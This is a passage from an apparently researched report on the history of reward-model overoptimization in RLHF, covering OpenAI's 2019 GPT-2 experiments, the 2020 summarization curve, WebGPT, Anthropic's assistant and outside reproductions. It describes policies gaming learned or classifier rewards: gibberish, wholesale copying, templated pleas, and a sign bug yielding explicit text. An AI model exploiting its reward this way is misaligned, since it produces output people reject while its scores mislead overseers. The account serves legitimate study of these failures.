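They also changed how the KL penalty worked. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the initial policy, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers instead chose a target divergence and had the program adjust β as training went on:

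e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The program caps this at 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the policy stays at 15 nats, β doubles in 35 steps. At 9 nats, β falls by 1 percent. The researchers set the target at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. For summaries, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

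With a fixed β, a policy can move further from its starting point if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The controller prevents this by raising β until the policy comes back, however large the reward. It doesn't determine which distance is safe, so the researchers still had to choose that number themselves.

### Text without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues first studied the method with a known reward, using a classifier in place of the human labelers. They trained the classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. They then trained a policy directly on that reward with no KL penalty.

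The researchers printed two of the policy's continuations for each of three unrelated passages of fiction, and all six were the same: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about +8.0, which means the classifier assigned its output a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

This output is both repetitive and meaningless. Without a penalty, a policy can be expected to collapse into repetition even under a perfect reward, but that doesn't explain why the output is meaningless. In a second run, the researchers added an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs but doesn't reward natural language. The continuations now varied but were still gibberish, with word fragments such as "prisingly", stray names and phrases like "Love this ride instantly". They scored just as well as the first set.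 The meaninglessness must therefore have come from the classifier, which was presumably trained only on real reviews and so hadn't learned to give low scores to a jumble of happy words.

The entropy bonus corresponds to the −log π half of the KL penalty. The other half rewards text that is likely under the initial policy, and these samples suggest that this reward keeps the language natural, which is consistent with the melody experiments.

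A rough calculation shows why the penalty is so effective against gibberish. If GPT-2 originally gave each of the 24 tokens in a nonsense string a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence from the original model of 24 × log 1,000, or about 166 nats, compared with a target of 10 nats for cheerful text.

With the penalty in place, the policy trained with the same classifier wrote readable English, but its sentences tended to sound like customer reviews. In a tense scene where a character rises to her feet as calmly as she can, one continuation began "I love this. I love this whole room." The penalty had prevented the nonsense, but the classifier still measured customer satisfaction rather than the cheerfulness of fiction. Labelers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to this one for 77 percent of the passages.

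Ziegler and colleagues also plotted the classifier's score against KL divergence, using a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The score kept rising as they let the policy move further from the original model, but they reported that the samples became less natural. No one rated the samples along the curve, so the plot cannot show where the text began to get worse.

For comparison, the researchers estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). This works only at small divergences. A policy 10 nats from the initial policy favors outputs that appear roughly once in e^10, or 22,000, of the initial policy's samples, and each further nat multiplies that number by 2.7. At larger divergences, the estimate required more samples than the researchers could practically draw, while the rewards of their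 trained policies kept rising.

In another test, meant to find out how many labels the method needed, the researchers used the classifier as the labeler. They trained a reward model on its choices, trained a policy against the reward model, and tracked the classifier's score, with the policy held at a distance of about 8 nats. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the score rose nearly as high as when the policy trained on the classifier directly. The researchers reported no fall in the score at that distance. Gao and colleagues later used a similar setup to find where the true score starts to fall.

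### A summarizer that copied

The summarization models kept their KL penalty and wrote fluent text, but they copied most of it from the source. When trained on human feedback alone, they copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news.

OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of each model's sentences that do not appear in the source. The copying figures below are 100% minus that share. To measure accuracy, the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

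| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised training on human summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Human feedback only | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Human writers | 1.1% | 3.3% | not checked | not checked |

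Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries even more often, for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles. They also preferred those three sentences to the model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

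The researchers disagreed with these verdicts. They thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. This was not always true on Reddit. The human summary of one long post about a musician the writer admired was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeler could reasonably have preferred three copied sentences. But the labelers' preference was nearly as strong for news articles, whose human summaries were more conventional.

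Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before training, which produced accurate summaries, so training reinforced the copying. The table fits this explanation, since the models that copied most were also the most accurate, and the supervised models often swapped names or merged separate events when paraphrasing. On this view, the labelers were following their instructions, and the result was a model that "at least does not lie".

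A preference for accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred copied text to human summaries that were also accurate. The other explanation is that they were saving time, since they could spot copying at a glance but had to read the source closely to check whether a summary was true. OpenAI described the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

Agreement rates offer some further evidence that the labelers shared a habit the researchers did not. When two labelers each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 46 percent of the time. A labeler and a researcher agreed 38 percent of the time, and two researchers 61 percent. Random picks would agree 25 percent of the time. But these figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives 46 percent for labelers and researchers, the same rate as for two labelers. The summaries also came from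 GPT-2 before it was trained on human preferences, when it seldom copied. The time-saving rule is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the results and did not test it separately.

The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent copying, because copied sentences were already likely. GPT-2 copied about 3.7 percent of its Reddit sentences before any fine-tuning. If that rate held for every post, a policy that always copied would have a KL divergence from GPT-2 of only −log 0.037, or 3.3 nats, per sentence. At β = 0.03, the penalty would be 0.1 points of reward, a tenth of a standard deviation. For news, the figures are 2.5 nats and a quarter of a point. Jaques and colleagues had encountered the same limit with their long carbon chains.

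A better reward model would not have helped. The people who had supplied the policy's training labels preferred its output in almost every comparison, so by their standard its quality had improved and there was no overoptimization to detect. To get a different result, the researchers would have had to change what the labelers did, by changing their instructions or checking their work more closely.

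An automatic score would not have settled the matter. On news, labelers preferred the copying model to the supervised model by 80 to 20, but its average ROUGE score was lower, at 28.7 compared with 31.1. Copying as such did not explain the lower score, because the first three sentences of the article scored 31.6.

The copying model was somewhat selective about which sentences it copied. Its summaries started with the article's first three words for 78 percent of news stories, but for only 1.4 percent of those that opened with a preamble, such as a label before a colon. The researchers could not attribute this to the reward model, because GPT-2 had also skipped preambles before it was trained on human preferences.

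The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs and counting copied sentences, and admitted that they had "failed to detect and penalize this behavior" while collecting labels. They had regularly labeled results themselves as a check during the project, but were uneasy about publishing numbers based on their own judgments. The accuracy counts in the table are the only such numbers they reported.

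### Labels collected before training or during it

Ziegler and colleagues also collected labels in two ways to test whether fresh labels mattered as much for text as they had in the Atari games. In offline collection, labelers saw only outputs from the initial policy, and the reward model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. In online collection, labelers kept judging new outputs from the policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. After the initial batch, they collected labels faster early in training, gathering three-quarters of the remaining labels by the halfway point.

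Collecting labels online rather than offline made no visible difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, human judges split evenly between the online and offline policies for cheerful text, and 52 to 48 for descriptive text. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the online policy 64 percent of the time on Reddit and 65 percent on news, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71 percent. The offline summaries were often inaccurate.

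The researchers suggested that style might be easy because it needs little data. Earlier work had shown that a language model trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. GPT-2 probably already represented something close to "cheerful", so the labels only had to identify it. The style policies also wrote short passages and stayed within 6 or 10 nats of their starting point, so the reward model had less unfamiliar text to score.

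Summaries may also have been harder because only 6 in 30 of GPT-2's were accurate before training. If the four options in a comparison were independent, about 41 percent of comparisons would have contained no accurate summary, and the labeler could only have picked the least bad. An offline reward model would then have learned relatively little about how a good summary differs from a mediocre one, much as the reward model in Pong was trained on many missed balls and few winning shots.

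This evidence is weaker than the Atari results. Online collection also scored 3 points higher in average ROUGE on news, but Ziegler and colleagues warned that this might be largely noise, since training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. The preference figures compare the same few runs. They also come from finished models, so they do not show whether the offline policy improved at first before its summaries got worse.

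Online labeling also made label quality hard to check, because Scale usually had only about 30 minutes to return each label. By the time the company identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had finished, and they partly blamed these conditions for their failure to catch the copying.

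The researchers had also hoped to strengthen the reward model by training it and the policy as a single network, so that it might improve along with the policy and stay too strong to exploit. Several attempts failed because the amounts of data were so unequal, with at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. For the next project, they planned to collect labels in large batches between training runs, which would give them time to check each batch.

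### A flipped sign

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Training should have maximized r − β log(π/ρ). If the whole expression changes sign, the policy earns reward for low scores and also for moving away from natural text, and the usual result is incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals evidently canceled out there, because the policy kept to natural language. In effect it was maximizing

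−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

The best policy for this objective is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β). It writes fluent text and favors whatever the labelers liked least.

The instructions for cheerful text told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative and not to choose one even if its tone was positive. Explicit text therefore got the lowest scores, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

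"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which a factory worker can pull to stop the production line. It would let any labeler halt a training run that was going wrong. This would help only if labelers saw the model's output during the run, so they may well have noticed the fault before the researchers did, with no quick way to report it. Since the labelers worked for the laboratory, their noticing it first would still count as a laboratory discovery.

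The failure was a bug rather than overoptimization, because the reward model scored the text correctly but the program trained the policy to minimize that score. Restoring the sign would have fixed it without new labels or a weaker optimizer.

The bug showed that the KL penalty can keep text readable even when the reward is wrong. The policy trained on the Amazon classifier without a penalty wrote cheerful nonsense, while the policy trained on a reversed reward with a penalty wrote readable text that was, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad output". The penalty discourages moves away from the initial policy whether or not they are improvements. Fluent output therefore shows that the penalty is working but is little evidence about the quality of the reward.

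### Wedding parties and Irish tunes

Two informal accounts describe what happened when a GPT policy trained on preferences moved further than intended, or further than the researchers' settings allowed.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), an essay on odd behavior in trained language models, recounts how Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI accidentally over-optimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text always ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the story led there in a reasonable way, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

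The anecdote is second-hand, and janus gives it as "something like this", without a date or samples. Christiano said the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, which matches the cheerful-text task of 2019, but nothing confirms that the anecdote is about that project. As far as he knew, no one at OpenAI investigated further.

The reward model may also not have made a mistake. A wedding party is a happy event, and a labeler asked for the most positive continuation might well choose one every time. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one kind of high-scoring text will seem absurd to anyone who reads twenty of its stories in a row, even if each story deserves its score. The labelers in the GPT-2 project compared continuations of one passage at a time, so their choices did not directly train the reward model to penalize an ending that appeared in every story. The wedding-party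 anecdote may describe collapse more than overoptimization in the strict sense.

The other account comes from outside OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues had released the 124-million-parameter model and their code for offline training. From November 2019 to January 2020, Gwern Branwen used the code to train a small GPT-2 on Irish folk tunes written as text. Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes 23 rounds of training and sampling, with about 7,400 ratings in total. In each comparison, Branwen listened to about ten seconds of two tunes and chose the better one.

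At first the policy could not learn, because the released code gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period near the expected end. Ziegler and colleagues had added this rule so that passages would stop at the end of a sentence. Tunes in this notation rarely contain periods, so nearly all of them got the same score. Branwen removed the rule.

Branwen also decided that the KL penalty was too strict for music and left the policy almost no room to explore. The code's target for descriptive text was 6 nats. Branwen raised it to 25 and cut the starting value of β from 0.15 to 0.02. The policy then often produced tunes that repeated the same few notes or bars, which the reward model scored highly even though a listener could hear the fault at once. Branwen suspected that the small reward model could not recognize exact repetition as a pattern, and compiled a long list of typical snippets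 so that a script could mark such tunes as losers.

Those automatic judgments went back into the training data, the remedy that had worked in the Atari games. In a later discussion, Branwen recalled that it had not helped much here, because the policy just found slightly different tunes.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the higher target. A tune of up to 256 tokens has far more room to diverge than a 24-token continuation, so 25 nats over a whole tune is a smaller change per token than 6 nats over a continuation. The reward model was also small, one person supplied all the ratings, and there was no matching set of ratings at the original target. In a blind test, tuned pieces won 93 of 210 comparisons with untuned ones, which could be due to chance. Branwen thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, since some tasks in the original project had needed up to 60,000.

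## Reddit summaries, 2020: human ratings at rising optimization strength

After the 2019 summarizer learned to copy, the OpenAI team changed how it collected labels. Stiennon, Ziegler, Christiano and colleagues kept most of the training method but used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people. The researchers then increased the optimization strength until the method failed, and had labelers rate the output at each stage.

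### Labels in batches

In 2019, labelers judged outputs while the policy was still training, which left little time to check their answers. For the new project, the researchers sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained the reward model on every label collected so far, and then trained a new policy against it.

The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. During paid training, new labelers compared summaries and, for some comparisons, immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers.

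When comparing pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4 percent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. In 2019, researchers had agreed with one another far more often than with labelers, but that gap had now disappeared. The rates from the two years aren't directly comparable, because labelers in 2019 chose among four summaries. Across the whole 2020 training set, which included other kinds of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time.

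The copying did not recur. In the larger policy's summaries, 46 percent of the word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size.

The project also cast doubt on part of the 2019 diagnosis, since some of the apparent carelessness that year may have been a fair response to poor reference summaries. Labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, so the researchers examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 cases the labeler had strongly preferred the article's opening. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites write these summaries for people who have already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had been reasonable.

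Batch labeling left the reward model fixed throughout each training run, as it had been when the Atari agents found loopholes. The researchers partly compensated by including each round's optimized summaries in the next batch. After training the third reward model, they added about 17,600 comparisons before training the final one. Roughly 15,000 of these included at least one summary optimized against the third model or its larger counterpart.

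### Better than the human summaries

The data came from Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and used those summaries as references. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references, and about 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

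Part of that lead came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length statistically, the larger policy's win rate fell to about 65 percent. Labelers gave 45 percent of its summaries a perfect overall score of 7, compared with 23 percent of the references.

The researchers set the KL coefficient β to 0.05 for both policies. At the end of training, the KL divergence from the initial policy was 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 nats for the larger one.

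### Turning up the optimization

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize against a reward model before it gave "useless evaluations". The model was trained on comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, so its scores were likely to become unreliable with enough optimization, as ROUGE scores had for Paulus and colleagues.

The researchers trained several policies, each with a different β, against the third of their four generations of reward model, a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The policy moved 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05. The most heavily optimized policy moved about 250 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that distance would have been 12.5 points of reward, so its β was presumably much lower.

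Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references, which gave a measured win rate for every policy. The researchers also calculated a predicted win rate from the reward model's scores, since the difference between two scores converts into a probability. For example, a summary that scores 2 points above the reference should win 88 percent of the time. They plotted both rates against the KL divergence.

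*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) counts the comparisons in OpenAI's public dataset by the policy that wrote each summary, which gives an idea of the effort involved. In the validation data, six policies have names that give a KL divergence and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the third reward model. Each has at least 740 comparisons with the references. Judging by their names, these policies are probably the points on the curve. The last column below shows how many times more likely a typical token has become than it was under the initial policy, calculated from the divergence by assuming that each summary uses all 48 tokens.

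| KL divergence in the policy's name (nats) | Comparisons with references | Typical increase in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 794 | 1.04 times |
| 6 | 812 | 1.13 times |
| 9 | 1,084 | 1.2 times |
| 22 | 810 | 1.6 times |
| 69 | 810 | 4.2 times |
| 260 | 740 | 225 times |

With light optimization, labelers preferred the summaries to the initial policy's, as the reward model predicted. As optimization increased, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the measured rate fell behind it and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

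OpenAI adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references. Further optimization therefore took the policy into a range where the reward model had seen little human writing, which may be part of the reason its scores became unreliable there.

This failure was visible in the labelers' ratings, whereas the copying in 2019 had not been. Nobody had taught the 2020 reward model to favor the summaries it now scored highest, and labelers rejected those summaries as soon as they saw them.

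### The summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from the most heavily optimized policy, including the one about gymnastics quoted at the start of this report. All eight contain a string of question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", the same insult and a closing plea with "pls". Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and six mention a compromise, whether the post is about an employee who watches Netflix all day or a girlfriend who still talks to her ex.

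The researchers point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The policy filled in a template with details such as a landlord or a girlfriend, but the template also added claims. In the summary of the gymnastics post, for example, the poster is accused of putting off the hobby for logistical reasons, and his question about his age is left out.

The reward models performed well on ordinary text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 93 percent of the time. When comparing summaries from the small supervised model, it agreed with a labeler 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as two labelers agreed with each other (69 percent). Those figures alone gave developers little reason to expect the template.

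Other tests did find weaknesses, including one that resembles the pleas for help. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from forums where people do want advice, so a closing question was often part of a good summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. The over-optimized policy was trained against an earlier reward model, which the researchers did not test this way, so the link is only suggestive. But a preference that does little harm in ordinary summaries could well lead an over-optimized policy to end every summary with "pls halp".

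The larger reward model also did worse than people when an improvement shortened the summary. It scored the edited version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time (an appendix gives 66.0 and 76.2 percent). When the improvement lengthened the summary, the reward model and the human judges each favored the edited version about 89 percent of the time.

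The labelers also preferred longer summaries, so the reward model exaggerated a real preference. In pairs from the larger supervised model, labelers chose the longer summary 57 percent of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 60 percent of the time. The 48-token limit restricted how far the policies could exploit this. The limit may also explain why the over-optimized summaries are so dense, since a policy that can't write more can raise its reward only by changing which words it uses.

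### Reward models against ROUGE

Best-of-n sampling let the researchers compare the reward models to ROUGE, the older word-overlap score. ROUGE and the reward models use different scales, so the same β would have a different effect with each. Best-of-n avoids this because it depends only on how a measure ranks the summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, the two final reward models and an earlier reward model trained on about three-quarters as much data. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one each measure ranked highest, which labelers then compared with the reference summary. The quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner than that of summaries chosen by any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower win rate.

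ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it used the reference summary, written by the post's own author, while the reward models were given only the post and the candidate. ROUGE measures overlap with the reference, so choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by ROUGE means picking the one closest in wording to that summary.

ROUGE also became less useful as a measure as the summaries improved. It matched labelers' preferences on about 57 percent of pairs from the supervised models but only about 50 percent of pairs from the larger human-feedback policy, no better than chance. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from about 70 to 62 percent. Labelers agreed with each other less often on these pairs (60 percent, down from 71), so at least some of the drop probably reflects harder comparisons.

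This comparison covers only mild optimization. By the usual estimate, best-of-2,048 sampling moves at most 6.6 nats from the initial policy, far less than the distance at which the worst summaries appeared. The comparison shows that a learned reward can be optimized further than a crude formula before quality falls, but not how the final reward models would have performed at 250 nats.

### What the curve left open

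The curve comes from one task and one reward model, which the team had replaced by the time it published. The final reward model's training data included summaries from policies as far as 19 nats from their starting point, so it may have stayed accurate under stronger optimization. But none of those summaries came from the policy at 250 nats, and nobody reported how the final model would have scored the template.

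Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the six policies in the table are the ones on the curve, each win rate is based on at least 740 comparisons and has a standard error of less than 2 points. But each point seems to come from a single training run, and the 2019 project had found that runs with identical settings could produce quite different results. The six points are also too widely spaced to show exactly where quality peaks, with none between 22 and 69 nats or between 69 and 260.

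The experiment also didn't test how the peak depends on the size of the reward model or the number of labels. Stiennon and colleagues did find that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. To learn whether such small gains would let a policy train much further before it got worse, they would have had to measure the whole curve again for many reward models.

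Measuring such a curve with human ratings takes many hours of labeling. Evaluating the six policies took about 5,000 comparisons. The researchers say that the full training set of nearly 65,000 took thousands of labeler hours. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took about two minutes or more, and one curve would need over 150 hours of labeling, compared with about five hours for the same number of Atari labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to avoid this labeling.

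### Reviews and a later reproduction

NeurIPS 2020 accepted the paper, but in the published reviews only one of the four reviewers mentions the curve. That reviewer, summarizing the paper, reads it as a reason to balance the learned reward against distance from the supervised model. None of the four lists overoptimization among the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

The reviewers mostly discussed whether the work was new enough and whether too much of it was in the appendix. One asked whether training on ROUGE might have worked as well, a question the best-of-n comparison in the published paper partly answers. The same reviewer asked whether the researchers had tested their claim that batch labeling was better than labeling during training. The paper contains no such test, and the larger models and closer supervision of labelers could also explain the improvement. Another reviewer wanted more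 analysis of how the training pairs affected the reward model. Two reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied, one of them from 2 to 6.

The failure appeared again when Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, Mila and elsewhere rebuilt the method. They trained publicly available Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's released comparisons, repeating the whole process with four random seeds at each size. The policies improved with size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80 percent of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

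Two of the four smallest policies ended about 50 and 85 nats from where they had started, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. The researchers found words run together without spaces in the output, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The meaning was still recognizable, as it had been in OpenAI's over-optimized summaries, though those had a different quirk.

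OpenAI had produced its bad summaries deliberately, but Huang and colleagues got theirs by accident, with β at 0.05, the value that had worked for OpenAI's main policies. At that setting, a KL divergence of 85 nats lowers a policy's reward by 4.25 points, and the policy's higher scores more than offset this penalty. Both runs finished with a higher penalized reward, the quantity that training maximized, than the other small models.

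GPT-3.5 is a weaker standard than trained labelers, and it seems to have judged summaries differently from the small reward models from the outset. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it on only about 40 percent of comparisons, less than chance, although they matched the human labels 63 percent of the time. That disagreement could explain some of the low win rates, but it is unlikely to explain the missing spaces. The larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73 to 77 percent of comparisons, and the researchers reported no collapse in the policies trained against them. But those policies were also larger, so the reproduction doesn't show whether the size of the policy or of the reward model accounts for the difference.

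## Question-answering and chat models before and at release, 2021–2022

In the two years after it trained its Reddit summarizers, OpenAI used the same kind of training on models that answered questions and followed instructions. Anthropic did the same. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had moved there after the Atari work. By the end of 2022, anyone could try one of these models. Their developers already expected overoptimization, but some had measured it much more carefully than others.

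### Sixty-four attempts at an answer

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The models searched the web through a text-only browser, quoted passages and wrote answers with references. They first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on some 16,000 of these comparisons. Each comparison took around ten minutes, so the full set must have taken roughly 3,600 hours.

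The researchers optimized against the reward model using reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) to mitigate overoptimization, and using best-of-n sampling from the imitation model, with n up to 64. With the largest model, labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain imitation model's answers 68 percent of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning policy's answers only 58 percent of the time. These are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 in log odds, the scale on which reward models are trained. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final systems.

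WebGPT used 64 samples per question with its largest model because of computing costs. For a fixed budget per question, a developer can run a larger model or draw more answers from a smaller one, and increasing both model size and the number of answers worked best. Efficient combinations were 4 samples for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 for the largest. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56 percent of the time.

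Nakano and colleagues offered overoptimization as one of several possible explanations for why best-of-n outperformed reinforcement learning, but they did not test the explanations separately. Best-of-n needs no tuning, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. They also wrote that the reward model "can easily be overoptimized", especially by reinforcement learning, possibly because it had been trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies.

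The KL divergences from the initial policy are consistent with that suspicion. By the usual formula, best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the initial policy. The largest reinforcement-learning policy moved about 12 nats, but its gain was less than half that of best-of-64. The researchers chose to stop its training there after labelers compared policies at a couple of different KL budgets.

To save on labeling, Nakano and colleagues ran many of their other experiments with a "validation" reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, in place of human labelers. It predicted labelers' preferences well for best-of-n sampling. They vouched for it only when no policy had been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, although developers would most want a check on policies trained that way.

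The WebGPT researchers also expected the labels to cause problems. Labelers judged whether an answer's references supported it, without doing their own research. This rewards a model for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing, and the researchers saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Labelers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some labelers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one.

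The KL penalty hardly restrained these policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A response that scores 0.1 points higher than another has a predicted win rate of 52.5 percent. At OpenAI's coefficient of 0.02, a divergence of 100 nats would have meant a penalty of 2 points. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty might be "wholly unnecessary", but they wanted to know how far they could trust the reward model without it.

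The most direct check is to have people compare the policy at different stages of training, which is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore borrowed the idea of a test set from supervised learning:

1. Split the human comparisons into two random halves.
2. Train one reward model on each half.
3. Train a policy by reinforcement learning against one of them, the "train" model.
4. Score the policy throughout with the other, the "test" model, which has had no influence on it.

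Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on the same held-out texts before comparing scores across models.

In every run, the train and test scores agreed early on, but the test score later fell below the train score. In the main experiment, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. From then on, part of the policy's gain came from peculiarities of one half of the data. This gap marks the start of exploitation rather than the peak in quality, because the test score can still rise while it trails the train score.

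The researchers repeated the test with seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and the small policies eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. The evidence is somewhat hard to interpret, because nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward models involved text by 52-billion-parameter models. Small policies write differently, so the reward models had less relevant data on them, and the small policies' training was also less stable.

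The split-data test can miss errors that both reward models share, a limit the researchers acknowledged when they called the test "not conclusive". If labelers tend to choose longer replies, both halves of the data contain that preference and both models learn it. If neither half contains anything like a certain strange reply, both models may overrate it. Agreement between the two scores is therefore only weak evidence that they are accurate. The exception that Nakano and colleagues made for their validation model also supports this conclusion.

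Bai and colleagues also checked the reward model's predictions for their final models against human ratings. Labelers' ratings rose considerably during training, but the reward model had predicted a significantly larger rise. Much of the gap arose because the policy wrote a single reply to a conversation produced by other models during training, whereas labelers had whole conversations with it. When the reward model scored those conversations, its prediction came much closer to the ratings. Errors in the reward model may explain some of the remaining gap.

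Their remedy was a slower version of the one from the Atari experiments. Roughly every week, they collected comparisons on their best current policies, then trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. To test whether this helped beyond adding data, they trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came only from early models, while the other was an even mixture of comparisons from early models, best-of-n models and policies already trained with RLHF. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This comparison was better controlled than the 2019 comparison of online and offline labels, though it still included only one pair of runs.

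### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues noticed that for much of training, reward rose in nearly a straight line when they plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence. They offered a short explanation. Write the trained policy as π = ρ + δ, where ρ is the initial policy and δ is the change in each output's probability. The changes add up to zero, so when they are small,

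KL(π‖ρ) ≈ ½ Σ δ²/ρ,

and the average reward changes by Σ δ·r. Doubling every δ doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The researchers took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF training makes only small changes in this sense.

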